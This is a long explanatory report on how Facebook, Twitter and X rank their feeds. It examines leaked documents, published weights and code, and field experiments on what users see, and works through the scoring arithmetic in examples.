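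Facebook also tried to push bad posts down after scoring them, but this didn't always work. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion or more. Halving a score of 400 drops a post out of sight, but a post with a billion points still has 500 million and stays at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Someone who had only the list of points, or only the rule about halving, would not have predicted this problem.

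### Did Facebook single out anger?

The Washington Post, which broke the emoji story, headlined it "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". Techdirt objected that love, haha, wow and sad also earned five points, and that readers could easily conclude from the article that Facebook had chosen to promote anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The fivefold weight therefore gave far more points to "love" than to "angry" across the site.

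The objection is right about intent. Nothing in the reported documents suggests that Facebook set out to reward anger, and Techdirt notes that by 2019 it was demoting posts that drew an unusual share of angry reactions. But a feed ranks individual posts, and site-wide totals are a poor guide to the posts on which anger is common. Suppose, with invented numbers and no adjustment for closeness, that one post is likely to get 100 likes and another 40 likes and 30 angry reactions. The first earns 100 points and the second earns 40 + (30 × 5) = 190, so the second ranks higher, although fewer people respond to it and nearly half of them are angry. With the angry reaction's weight at zero, it earns 40. Giving all the emotions the same weight was enough to produce the effect the employee had asked about in 2017.

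Techdirt also points out that comments counted for much more than any emoji, which deserved more attention than it got. Ten significant comments under the second post would add 300 points, twice as much as the 30 angry reactions. An argument in the comments could therefore raise a post's ranking even after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions.

Facebook's replies mostly concerned causes and intentions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. On the emoji, another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said Facebook was working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including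 content with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show less of it. Stone's answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the staff memos, that the formula rewarded hostile posts and encouraged people to write more of them.

### The Facebook Papers as evidence

The leak is especially useful because it contains experiments that no outsider could have run, such as changing the weight on an emoji for a random group of Facebook users, or removing downstream MSI for health posts and counting the false ones that remained. On the last of the four checks, whether a disclosure shows effects, the papers do better than anything YouTube has published about its ranking. Their authenticity has also held up well. In the replies above, Facebook's spokespeople disputed what the documents meant but did not call them fake.

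It is harder to know how far to rely on any one document. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff said that most of the papers are posts and comment threads from the company's internal social network, where anyone could write about anything. Many of the writers had no part in the decisions they discussed, and the redactions removed names and job titles, so readers often can't tell which writers were involved. This matters more for the quotable remarks that filled much of the coverage than for launch announcements or tables of test results.

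The documents are also a selection. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of them for the technology site Gizmodo. They left out parts one and three of a series of notes explaining MSI because those parts contained sensitive information about the company. In another document, an employee lamented that Facebook had withdrawn an internal tool that helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. If Facebook's own staff needed a tool for that, outsiders can't work it out from memos. The papers don't include the running code or the trained prediction models, so nobody could use them to recompute even one user's feed.

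News outlets reported even simple facts differently. The table above uses Metz's figure of 15 points for an event RSVP, but Hagey and Horwitz list it at 30. Wider access to the original documents helps settle such conflicts. In Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), scholars asked for access so that they could judge which internal findings were conclusive. An anonymous source had sent Harvard roughly 20,000 images of more than 800 documents, and the university opened a searchable public archive about two years later, in October 2023, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, asked for more than 800 redactions. Harvard's team made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or outsiders.

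By then the numbers were at least two years old. Facebook had changed MSI several times in 2020 alone, and its spokeswoman described the formula as "continually updated". Leaked documents can only describe a system up to the day the source loses access, and documents that a company hands over under a court order are also a snapshot.

### The 2020 election experiment

A system that keeps changing is a problem even for researchers to whom the company gives access. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to a large study with academics. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes the terms. Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the content of the papers.

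Guess and colleagues published one of the resulting papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, in the journal Science in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change substantially. Many readers took these results as evidence that the ranking algorithm wasn't to blame for polarisation, and perhaps even protected people from misinformation.

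The following year, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the control group's feed had changed. Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta made around the election to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment.

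A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the original study, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Say the shares were 5.9% and 10%. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 7.8% without them, or 22% lower than the chronological feed's. But the election came 40 days into the 90-day experiment. If the changes affected only the remaining 50 days, the gap without them would be about 32%. On either assumption, the ranked feed would still show less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

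The calculation can't go further because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted any post by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting. Views may also have fallen for reasons besides ranking, since election news was changing fast. The finding about political attitudes is even harder to adjust, because people who left the ranked feed that autumn left one that Meta had made calmer than usual, so they may have had less to gain from leaving.

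Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, and both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The paper had warned that results might differ under another ranking system. Science published the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024), by Thorp and Vinson. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said that the paper did not warrant a correction but that people who cited it should know of the concerns.

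The emergency changes had not been entirely secret. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, November 2020) reported that employees were asking whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. But the public didn't know exactly when each change was made or what effect it had, and for most of the 63 changes it still doesn't. Platforms don't register ranking changes in advance, as the academics had done with their experiment. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knew it was being studied could, in principle, improve its feed for the duration. They don't claim that Meta did so, and the election is another obvious reason for the changes.

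Two further limits would remain even if Meta had not changed its ranking. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline unless the researchers say which posts it draws on, because a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues, as Narayanan did about A/B tests, that randomised trials are poorly suited to studying society-wide outcomes such as polarisation.

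Outsiders can also look for changes in ranking by tracking how users react to posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) does this with nearly a decade of data on reactions to news. The method needs no permission to alter anyone's feed, and a large shift should show up over so long a period. It is much worse at separating one change from another, especially because platforms often introduce changes gradually and around events such as elections, when people's interest in news is changing anyway.

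### Meta's system cards

In June 2023 Meta released 22 "system cards", web pages that explain how software orders posts in different parts of Facebook and Instagram. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) as part of a commitment to openness. He added that Meta couldn't safely reveal everything, because some signals would help people get around its defences against harmful content.

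The current version of Meta's card for the main feed, *Facebook Feed AI system*, is dated 24 June 2026. According to the card, about 500 posts reach the final scoring. It lists significant predictions, such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post, but gives no weights. For each prediction, it includes examples of the data used, some as specific as how often someone has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days.

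A companion page from Meta on feed ranking comes a little closer. It says the feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and it groups the main ones by how well they identify valuable posts, but lists them alphabetically within each group. The top group includes predictions of how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, and of how many further comments or replies the post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. These look a lot like MSI and its downstream version, though Meta doesn't use either name there. A survey-based prediction of whether a user will find a post "worth your time" is in a lower group.

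Meta, like YouTube, says that the importance of each prediction varies with the person and the post, but either company could still apply a single formula to all people and posts. Clegg's worry about evasion applies most clearly to the signals that detect harmful content. It applies less clearly to the weight given to a comment, although people would certainly try to exploit that weight too.

Facebook's emoji reactions suggest how much a description without numbers can leave out. When Facebook introduced them, Techdirt recalls, the company told the public that all of them would count equally and "a little more" than a like. They did count equally, but each counted five times as much as a like. A system card written in 2018 in today's format could have listed the chance of a reaction among its predictions, and that entry could have stayed the same while the weight on the anger reaction fell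 from five to zero.

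## Twitter, 2023: published code, published weights and what experiments added

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed and, separately, the weights in its ranking formula. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release, Narayanan noted that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in late 2022, promised that any interested person would be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy", what the feed would probably show to users. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reproduces his post. The release fell well short of that promise, but it let outsiders work through the ranking arithmetic of a real feed for the first time.

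### From 1,500 candidates to a score

Twitter's feed followed the usual design. In a blog post about the release, Twitter said the system selected about 1,500 candidate posts, on average half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network with about 48 million parameters and thousands of inputs then predicted ten actions for the ranking formula.

Other rules adjust the score, and anyone could read some of them in the code. *Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023), an annotated guide to the release, points out a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Another rule stops one author from filling the feed by multiplying the score by 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.25, where k is the number of posts by that author already placed in the feed. An author's first post keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than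 25%.

### Two tables of weights

Twitter put the weights in a README (an explanatory text file) in a second repository, which held its machine-learning code. Someone who read only the main repository would have missed them. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) credits Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding the file.

Twitter changed the table soon after the release, and both versions still circulate.

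| Predicted action by the user | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweets it | 1 | 1 |
| Replies to it | 27 | 13.5 |
| Replies, and the post's author engages with the reply | 75 | 75 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11* | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 11* | 10 |
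| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Asks to see less, or mutes or blocks the author | −74 | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 | −369 |

*In the first version, only the larger of these two predictions counted.

The file's history settles the disagreement over whether a reply had a weight of 27 or 13.5. Brigadir and Boykis copied the first table, which gave 27. Twitter then made the one early change that Narayanan noted. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values, including 13.5 for a reply, and reports Twitter's explanation that the earlier weights were left over from when Jack Dorsey was chief executive. If that report is right, the first table was already out of date when Twitter published it, though nothing in the table indicated this.

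By coincidence, the ratio 27 also appears in both tables, but for different signals. Messing wrote within days of the release that a reply was worth 27 retweets. This matches the first table, in which a reply equals 27 retweets or 54 likes. Bekavac and Mayer, summarising Messing in 2026, say that a reply was worth 27 likes. This matches the later table, in which a reply equals 13.5 retweets or 27 likes.

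A worse confusion came from reading the wrong file. Social Media Today repeated a list shared on Twitter that weighted likes at 30, retweets at 20 and replies at 1, which reverses the order in the README. Messing warned that people who claimed to have found ranking parameters in the code were looking at numbers from the search software that gathers candidates. Twitter's wording probably added to the confusion. The company had said it would not release "model weights", which to engineers means the millions of numbers inside a trained neural network, and Social Media Today took the list as evidence that Twitter had released them after all.

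### A worked example

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model compares two posts for the same user. Post A is a pleasant photo, and post B is an opinion that people argue about. The later weights give these scores, leaving out the other six actions:

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
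| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Reply answered by the author | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.185 |
| Score | | | 0.185 | | 0.39 |

The user is less than half as likely to like post B as post A, but B scores about twice as much and ranks higher. If the estimated chance of a report on B rises from 0.0005 to 0.0011, B loses 0.406 points instead of 0.185. Its score drops to 0.169, and A ranks first.

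The order therefore depends on the difference between 5 and 11 expected reports per 10,000 showings. The weights are exact, but outsiders cannot estimate the chance of a report that precisely, because only the trained model produces the estimate and Twitter did not release the model.

The order also depends on which table of weights is used. With the first version's weight of 27 for a reply, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.574 even at the higher chance of a report, so a reader who relied on that table would have wrongly concluded that B was still ahead.

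The weights in the table apply to the predicted probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not to counts of likes and reports. A post that the user is certain to like earns 0.5 points for the like, and an estimated 0.14% chance of a report is enough to cancel them. The weights are often read as applying to counts. For example, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party web guide, says that a post needs 738 likes to make up for one report, based on dividing 369 by 0.5.

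### What the weights say about Twitter's priorities

The table appears to show that Twitter wanted conversation. Allen noticed that it resembled Facebook's meaningful social interactions, and the later ratio of 27 likes to a reply is close to Facebook's 30 likes to a significant comment. Brigadir and Boykis also took the high weights on replies as a sign that Twitter wanted to be a "town square", but they add that the formula doesn't distinguish friendly conversations from hostile ones unless the user also mutes, blocks or reports.

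The README gives a less exciting reason for the large numbers. In a passage quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter explained that it had originally set the weights so that each action would, on average, contribute a nearly equal amount to the score. Rare actions need large weights to do that. If likes and replies contribute equally, then

0.5 × average P(like) = 13.5 × average P(reply)

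and the average chance of a like is 27 times the average chance of a reply. On this account a weight of 13.5 could mean only that people seldom reply.

Twitter added that it had since adjusted the weights periodically "to optimize for platform metrics", so the account can't fully explain them. The weight on replies fell from 27 to 13.5, either because replies had become twice as common relative to likes or because Twitter had reduced their share of the score, and the table doesn't show which. The weight on video is also odd. Even if a user is certain to watch half of a video, that adds only 0.005 points, as much as a 1% chance of a like. Video and likes would contribute equally only if the average chance of a like were below 1%.

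Twitter didn't name the platform metrics in that passage. Brigadir and Boykis note that the company publicly gave its goal as "unregretted user minutes" but that nobody outside knew how it measured them. This is a serious gap in the disclosure, because the weights are only the current means to that goal. None of the ten actions is a survey answer. The closest to a satisfaction signal is negative feedback, but most users who are mildly dissatisfied with a post probably scroll past it without pressing anything.

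The table was still useful. Narayanan concluded from it that users can improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they don't want, since negative feedback has a high weight. He was also glad to find no weight for dwelling on a post while scrolling, because rewarding that tends to promote things people stare at but wouldn't choose. Researchers have used the weights to model the feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulated ranker with weights of 13.5 for replies, 1 for retweets and 0.5 for likes. Twitter had published no weight for quote posts, so the simulation's designers had to choose a weight of 2 themselves. They also had to train their own model, which uses 18 inputs where Twitter's takes thousands. The published weights make such a simulation more realistic, but it still differs from Twitter's ranker.

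### What Twitter withheld

Twitter released its training code, but not the trained model or the users' data, and suggested running the code on simulated data. Narayanan thought this was a worthwhile exercise for engineers but of little value to anyone studying what spreads on the platform.

For most kinds of policy violation, Twitter withheld even the training code for its safety classifiers, the models that detect abusive or otherwise forbidden posts, because it feared that people would use the code to evade them. Narayanan considers this omission significant because platforms increasingly push borderline posts down without telling anyone. Messing found the names of labels such as "Do Not Amplify" in the code, but you can't tell from a name why a post gets the label or how often Twitter applies it.

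Brigadir and Boykis list other missing parts: most of the configuration files (only seven were included), the advertising system, and the code's multi-year change history.

Messing saw nothing to suggest that the published code was fake, but called it "highly redacted". Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, quotes a former Twitter executive who said that any attempt to open up the algorithm without the data was dishonest. That goes too far, given how much people learned from the weights alone, but it is a fair criticism of Musk's promise that readers could work out what users would see. Working that out requires the trained model and each user's data.

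The release caused a scandal because the code contained labels for whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". According to comments in the code, Twitter used the labels only to collect metrics, and Musk said he hadn't known about them. Twitter deleted the code for these labels two hours after publishing it.

Many of the first reactions were wrong, because the labels never entered the ranking formula. Messing argues that they could still matter, since Twitter fed metrics based on them into its A/B testing platform. If engineers drop a change because it reduces the reach of one group's posts, the group label has affected the feed without having a weight in the formula. Readers can't tell from the code alone whether this happened.

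### Why a fourfold boost isn't fourfold reach

The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a Twitter Blue subscription. The default multiplier was 4 for viewers who followed the author and 2 for those who didn't. Twitter had advertised priority for subscribers' replies, but Narayanan pointed out that its subscription page didn't mention the boost for ordinary posts. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 code also exempted subscribers from the usual rule that a post could reach strangers only if someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author.

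The subscription boost of 2 and the multiplier of 0.75 for unfollowed accounts combine to give 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. A subscriber the viewer doesn't follow would therefore outrank a non-subscriber the viewer follows, if the model predicted equal engagement with their posts.

Subscribing did not necessarily double or quadruple an author's audience, even though it multiplied the scores of their posts by those amounts. In the example above, if only post A's author subscribes and the viewer follows that author, A's score quadruples from 0.185 to 0.74, which moves it to the top, well above B's 0.39. The twofold boost would raise A's score only to 0.37, leaving it just behind B.

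In a real feed, each post is ranked against about 1,500 others, and users see only a small fraction of them. A boost from 900th place to 200th therefore probably gains a post no views, while a boost from 60th to 5th gains it a view it would otherwise have missed.

Those views then affect other people's feeds. A post that climbs in a few feeds collects likes and replies, and Messing explains that this fresh data soon dominates the model's predictions for the post. The predictions then rise for users who haven't seen it, and it climbs further. Narayanan concludes that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, and that only Twitter could know the figure, if it had run an A/B test.

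### Old code and expensive data

When Musk pledged to keep the public code current, he also said that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates after the first release, in July 2023 and September 2025. The front page of the repository, Twitter's *X's Recommendation Algorithm*, showed 31 commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2025. If the company had really changed its system every two days, it would have made about 450 changes by then. (X published a separate, rewritten repository in 2026.)

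The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines of code, but outsiders could learn less from it about what the feed rewarded. It contains 30 weights, all zero by default, and X sets the real values outside the code. Five of the weights are for time spent on a post, the kind of signal that Narayanan had been glad not to find in 2023. Nobody outside the company can tell from the code whether X uses these five.

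The explicit subscriber multipliers of 4 and 2 also no longer run, but the ranking model takes an author's paid status as an input. Readers of the 2023 code could see how much the boost raised a score. In the 2025 version, paid status may raise or lower a score, but readers can't see by how much because the model is unpublished.

X also left three 2023 systems for assembling the feed in the repository, which can mislead readers because the new version never calls them. They refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the code, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported on mechanisms X no longer runs if they hadn't checked which parts of the code were still connected to the feed.

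Meanwhile Twitter made it much harder to compare the code with what people saw. Outside researchers had long collected posts through the company's API, an interface that lets other software request data. Messing put the new price of access at $500,000 a year. At that price, a researcher in April 2023 could no longer afford the data needed to see what the published ranking formula did. Narayanan wrote that Twitter had also fired the team responsible for algorithmic transparency and had nearly ended the modest observational research that the API allowed.

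### What users said they wanted

Two research teams nevertheless tested the feed on real users without needing the code. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran their test in February 2023, before the code was released and while they could still use the API, and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered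 their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more hostile posts than the chronological order did. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of answers about chronological posts. Anger expressed by authors was 0.47 SD higher overall and 0.75 SD higher among political posts. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 SD higher. Participants felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the posts.

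The ranking also did little to give people what they said they wanted. Participants rated ranked posts only 0.06 SD higher than chronological ones overall, and they rated ranked political posts 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking that increased time spent also showed people political posts they said they wanted less.

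Nobody could have worked this out from the table of weights. The weight on replies rewards arguments as well as friendly chats, which suggests a more hostile feed, but the large penalties for blocking and reporting suggest a less hostile one. The outcome depends on how often hostile posts draw each response, and the only way to learn that is to look at which posts the feed shows.

Milli and colleagues also tested an alternative ranking. From the roughly twenty posts that each person had rated, they selected the ten that the person most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the other side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore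 leave them with a more one-sided feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of this. Because the test had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, it can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. They also rated every post, whereas people normally scroll past many. The study measured reactions immediately after reading, so it can't show whether the feed changes anyone's views over time.

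### Seven weeks with a different feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested those effects directly. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. In July 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. The 4,965 participants who completed the final survey kept to their assigned feed for seven weeks on average, and about 85% said they had complied most or all of the time.

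Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people used to the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people used to the ranked feed.

Switching it on had political effects. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed were:

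- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off had no comparable effect on attitudes (0.02 SD on the same index), although that part of the experiment was about three times as large and should have been better able to detect one.

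To find out why, the researchers compared the first 100 posts in each feed, which a browser extension had recorded for a smaller group of participants. The ranked feed had 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

People whom the researchers moved to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. To test this, the researchers compared these people's chronological feeds with those of people who had stayed off the algorithm. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, though the interval around this figure is wide. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow anyone, which would explain why their opinions did not change.

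This changes how to interpret the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. If a feed influences people by changing whom they follow, that design will miss the effect. We don't know whether this happened on Facebook, because nobody has tested switching the algorithm on there.

The explanation isn't certain for X either. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The results held when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. The attitude changes also seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

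The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings on polarisation differ. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading a post, and found that ranked posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Gauthier and colleagues asked about people's general feelings weeks later, by which time a brief reaction to a post may well fade. They found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties in either half of their experiment.

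The published weights gave readers no reason to expect the political results. The formula contains no term for political leaning or for news organisations, and following an account isn't among the ten actions. Yet the feed showed far fewer news posts and led people to follow accounts that continued to affect what they saw.

The experiments compare whole feeds, so they can't trace a result to a single weight. The conservative tilt might come from the choice of candidate posts, from predicted replies, from the boost for subscribers or from something Twitter never published. It may not have started with Musk, since an earlier study found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Only X could change the weight on replies and watch what happened, as Facebook's staff could with the weight on one emoji.

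Gauthier and colleagues also could not be sure that the ranking stayed the same for all seven weeks. X updated its public code that July, just as they were recruiting, but outsiders had no reliable way to tell when the live feed changed.

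## X, 2026: code without weights, then weights without the trained model

In January 2026 X opened a new public repository for a rewritten version of its feed, then expanded the repository in May and August. The January code contained the ranking formula but none of the weights. X published the weights in August, so outsiders now know how much each prediction counts, but they can't see the predictions because X has withheld the full trained model that makes them.

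### What each release added

In January Musk promised to update the code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code released that month covered the main stages of the feed, from gathering candidate posts to scoring them, but X left out the weights file, citing security. A reader could learn that a predicted reply raised a post's score, but not whether it counted for more than a like. The January code revealed less about weighting than the 2023 release, which included a table of weights.

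Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and said people could at least watch X struggle to improve it. According to researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the code didn't offer transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, wrote in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that it was unclear what part Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, played in choosing posts.

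The next big release came on 15 May, about four months later rather than four weeks. X added a small trained version of its ranking model (about 3 gigabytes) and a script that runs the whole process, from gathering candidate posts to ranking them. It also published code for placing advertisements and for classifying posts, for example as spam. People could now run a trained model, but it was a two-layer demonstration, so they couldn't use it to find out what the live model predicts for real users.

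The May code still lacked the weights. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a walkthrough of the code, describes the system as mostly one large model with some supporting code. But Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, found that it still contained a weighted sum covering 22 actions, with weights tuned by engineers. The scoring program refers to the file that X left out, so people couldn't compile it without making up weights.

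X filled this gap on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the new code was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights and the systems that filter out posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker and the scoring outside the company. That helps them check the arithmetic, but they would need the live model and users' histories to reproduce anyone's feed.

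| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Code for gathering and scoring posts, with the ranking formula | Weights and any trained model |
| 15 May | A small demonstration model, and code for advertisements and for classifying posts | Weights and the full trained model |
| 13 August | Weights, filters, and a tool that shows some users the labels on their posts | The full trained model and users' data |

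The label tool may be the most useful of these for an ordinary user. X's software attaches labels to accounts and posts, and some labels limit who sees a post. X's stated aim, quoted by Social Media Today, is that people should be able to find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach. Users in the test who posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of the labels X applied during that period.

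Fernandez (2026) points out in *X publishes more of its ranking code* that someone whose audience suddenly shrinks has never been able to tell whether the platform suppressed their posts or the posts got worse. A label on the posts that did badly is some evidence of suppression. But X offers the tool only to randomly chosen accounts that are at least a year old, and Fernandez found no indication that the file shows how much a label reduces reach. A file without labels doesn't show which happened either, because the ranking model might predict less engagement with those posts.

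### A ranker that reads a user's history

X calls its new model Phoenix. It has two jobs, and X's engineers use a separate network design for each.

To find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, u, and another turns each post into a list of the same length, v. The software then looks for posts with the highest value of

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

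During training, the networks learn to produce lists that match well for a user and a post the user is likely to engage with.

To rank posts, Phoenix uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. A transformer processes a sequence by computing how its items relate to each other. Here the sequence is a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on, followed by the candidate posts. For each candidate, the transformer estimates the probability that the user will take each kind of action. X's engineers prevent the candidates from influencing each other, so a post's predictions don't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

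This makes it safe to reuse scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that the software can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If a user refreshes within that time, the feed may draw on those posts again.

The old ranker was also a neural network. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out in 2023 that the code didn't directly specify how to rank posts, because models had learned this from users' behaviour. But engineers had chosen many of the network's inputs by hand. For example, an input might count how often a user had liked a particular author's posts, and anyone reading the code could see that X considered this relevant.

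X says it has now removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The transformer can learn from the raw record of likes that a user favours an author, but it stores what it learns across many unlabelled numbers. If it also learned that attacks on politicians draw replies from a certain user, the code would not show this. The published formula would only multiply the predicted chance of a reply by the weight given to replies.

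The number of predictions has also grown. X's description in May listed fifteen as examples, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in August.

X adds that it has eliminated "most heuristics", meaning rules of thumb written by engineers. This fits the prediction model better than it fits the whole feed. The August code contains quite a few such rules, which act after the weighted sum:

- If a post's negative points outweigh its positive ones, its score drops below that of every other post.
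- One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the 15th or 16th place, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it.
- Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow.
- A final step trades some of the score for variety, so that the feed isn't full of similar posts.

A separate set of filters decides whether X may show a post. A post by someone the user follows skips 26 of the checks that apply to a stranger's post, so X can hide a post from strangers while still showing it to the author's followers. One filter handles Brazilian electoral law for the country's 2026 elections. Outsiders can read all of these rules, which affect what people see but aren't in the table of weights.

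### The August weights and the 468 likes

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copies the weights from the repository. The main ones are:

| Predicted action by the user | Weight in August |
|---|---|
| Copies a link to the post | 20 |
| Replies, quotes the post or sends it by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Likes it | 0.5 |
| Clicks on it | 0.4 |
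| Spends time on it | 0.004 per second |
| Opens the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The table shows that X rewards time spent on a post, which the 2025 code left unclear. In August X gave each predicted second a weight of 0.004, so ten predicted seconds add 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution may differ if the model rescales its predictions.

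X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. But none of the published weights is for a survey answer, so under those weights the answers don't directly affect the score.

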